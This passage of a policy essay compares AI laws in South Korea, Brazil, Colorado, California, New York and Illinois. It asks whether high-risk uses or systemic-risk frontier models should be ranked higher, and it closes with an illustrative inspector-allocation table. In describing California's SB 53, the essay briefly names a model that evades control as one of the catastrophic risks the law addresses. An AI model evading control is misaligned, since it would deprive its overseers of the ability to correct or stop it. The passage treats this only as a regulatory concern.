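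The high-impact duties are broader and do more for the people a system affects, while the compute-based duties give the government more information. Neither set carries strong penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Brazil's Senate passed AI Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version bans uses with "excessive" risk and puts stricter duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It sets separate rules for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk, which it defines by significant harm to individual and social rights instead of by computation. Before selling such a system, a developer would have to test it, document the remaining risks and publish a summary of the training data.

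The Brazilian high-risk category carries more duties. It requires an impact assessment, and people could demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and have a person review it. Both sets of duties could apply to a general-purpose system with systemic risk that an employer uses for hiring.

The Korean and Brazilian legislators applied both labels to systems, so they could have ranked one category above the other, but they kept the two separate. This weakens one explanation for the missing order in the EU, which is that legislators can't rank the categories because high risk applies to systems and systemic risk to models.

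### Colorado's law on decisions

In the United States, separate statutes usually cover the two tracks. Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the high-risk category and instead regulates technology that influences "consequential decisions" about people.

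The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets duties that apply when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The definitions contain no compute threshold, so a simple scoring program and a leading model count equally if an employer uses them in the same way.

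The new duties are lighter than those in the 2024 law. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duties that legislators removed, including reasonable care to prevent discrimination, risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. From January 2027, the developer of a hiring tool must tell employers what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limitations are. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's part in the decision.

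A rejected applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must offer if it is commercially reasonable. Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must give specific evidence for that claim.

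Enforcement may begin after the law's duties take effect. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The Colorado law mostly exempts general-purpose models. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for covered decision tools. The maker has no duties if someone builds the component into such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. The law also exempts a general assistant that informs consumers if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

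### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns "catastrophic" risk, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

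The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that large developers must publish a framework each year describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) adds that they must disclose the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. A rule that applied only to products on the market would not cover risks from internal use.

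California doesn't require audits of developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law that sets up government-approved auditors, whom developers may use voluntarily. The state may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for legislation that include safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

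California also regulates uses of AI in other statutes. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), the governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September. The act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A company that uses its own frontier model to help decide whom to dismiss could owe duties under both laws.

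New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also covers large developers of frontier models and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an earlier version defined risk more narrowly, counting a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it. California's law has none of these conditions. The two approaches differ in how much weight they give unlikely harms, which is also the main dispute between those who rank systemic risk above high risk and those who rank it below. Both legislatures could take a position on this when defining a single category, without comparing models with hiring tools.

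Illinois has enacted a third frontier law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and New York because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires annual audits. The state's rules for employers are in a separate law, its Human Rights Act. Since January 2026, that act has prohibited AI that discriminates against workers and required employers to notify workers of its use in decisions such as hiring.

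| Law | What triggers the duties | Which category carries more | Can one product meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulated product or listed use; for models, capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | High-risk systems, in checks before sale | Yes, one as a system and one through its model |
| South Korea | Listed field with significant effects; 10^26 operations | High-impact systems, in duties towards people | Yes, both apply to the system |
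| Brazil (Senate text) | Listed use; significant harm to rights from a general-purpose system | High-risk systems | Yes, both apply to the system |
| Colorado | Influence on a consequential decision | Only uses are covered | Only together with another state's model law |
| California | Certain employment decisions; 10^26 operations | Frontier models, in reporting | Yes, under separate statutes |
| New York | Hiring tools, under a New York City law; frontier models | Hiring tools in audits, models in incident reports | Yes, under separate laws |
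| Illinois | AI in employment decisions; frontier models | Frontier models, in audits | Yes, under separate statutes |

### What legislators' choices can prove

Stricter legal duties don't show which category is more dangerous, because jurisdictions differ on which category faces them. New York City requires an independent bias audit of a hiring tool within the year before an employer uses it. Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers, while employers mainly have to avoid discrimination and give notice. Ranking by strictness would put the same hiring tool above the same model in New York City and below it in Chicago, although neither is more dangerous in one city than in the other.

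The laws show that legislators can, in practice, cover both kinds of danger without agreeing on which ranks higher, which removes one reason to think a legislature must settle the ranking first. The number of laws adds little further evidence, because legislatures copy from each other. Brazil's drafters borrowed from the EU, and New York revised its law to resemble California's more closely.

Legislators also regulate general-purpose AI and high-risk systems separately for reasons unrelated to risk. American states often pass many narrow bills in one session, each with its own sponsors and opponents. Politics affects how heavy the duties are, too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its law while facing lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. Those lawsuits are not evidence that hiring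 tools had become safer since 2024.

### What separate tracks do well

Separate rules for the two categories suit products that fall into both. If an employer in Denver uses a hiring tool that runs on a large Californian developer's frontier model, the developer publishes its safety framework under California's law, the tool's maker documents the tool under Colorado's, and the employer notifies the applicants. They can all do this without anyone deciding whether a wrongful rejection matters more than a small chance of a cyberattack.

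Each law can also measure harm in a way that suits its subject. California's minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage would exclude almost every faulty hiring decision, because each decision harms one person. Colorado's right to a human review helps a rejected job applicant, but it would be useless to a patient in a hospital that has lost power. A single scale would have to convert one kind of harm into the other, which would raise all the doubts about adding up violations of rights.

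Legislators can revise one track without reopening the other, which puts the track with fewer defenders at a disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast. In that form, it would threaten laws like those of California and Illinois but leave most of Colorado's in place. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones.

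### Gaps and repeated work

The two state laws also leave a gap. The maker of the Denver hiring tool may want to know whether the underlying model favours men, which matters because the model is used in hiring. California's law makes the developer disclose catastrophic risks, which don't include ordinary bias in hiring. Colorado's law doesn't require the developer to help if it sold the model for general use and doesn't know about the tool. The EU reduces this problem by requiring developers to give information about their models to the companies that build on them.

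A product can also be dangerous without meeting either test. Gasiola sees a significant loophole in the AI Act, which has no way to reclassify a minimal-risk system that proves to pose a significant risk in a particular use. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers might be an example, because Annex III doesn't list companionship and the chatbot may run on a model below the compute threshold. Other parts of the Act, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, would cover only some of the ways the chatbot could hurt them.

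Legislators can close such a gap by adding a separate set of rules. California did so in September 2026 with SB 1119, which, according to Mondaq, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. Colorado also has a separate chatbot law. This approach deals with a known danger quickly, but each new statute has its own definitions, and a company with one general assistant may have to check all of them.

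Companies also repeat work. If a frontier model causes a serious incident, its developer may owe New York a report within 72 hours and California one within 15 days. Most of that repetition comes from states having separate laws and would exist even if every state ranked the categories the same way. Separate tracks for models and tools add work when one company makes both, because it has to keep two sets of documents and may have to explain the same failure to two authorities. Common forms and shared test results would reduce the repetition without a ranking.

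### Deciding what comes first

Setting priorities is the harder problem, and dividing the work between offices only hides it for a while. In Colorado the attorney general enforces the law on AI decisions, and in California the emergency services office receives the reports on catastrophic risk, so neither has to weigh harm to a rejected applicant against a possible attack. Whoever sets the budgets still has to decide how many staff to assign to each kind of risk.

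A simple ranking would be a poor guide to that decision, because the first inspector on a track usually prevents more harm than the fourth. Suppose a government can hire four inspectors and, with invented figures, expects each to prevent this much harm:

| Inspector on the track | High-risk systems | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 units | 80 units |
| Second | 60 units | 50 units |
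| Third | 30 units | 40 units |
| Fourth | 10 units | 20 units |

Four inspectors on high-risk systems would prevent 200 units of harm, and four on models would prevent 190. Two on each would prevent 290. A government that sent all four to whichever category it ranked first would lose about a third of the possible benefit.

However, the government could find the best split only because the table expresses both kinds of harm in the same units. To fill in such a table with real figures, officials would have to decide how many wrongful dismissals are as bad as one successful attack on a hospital. The two tracks let legislators pass laws without making that comparison, but the officials who divide the budget still make it, often without writing it down.
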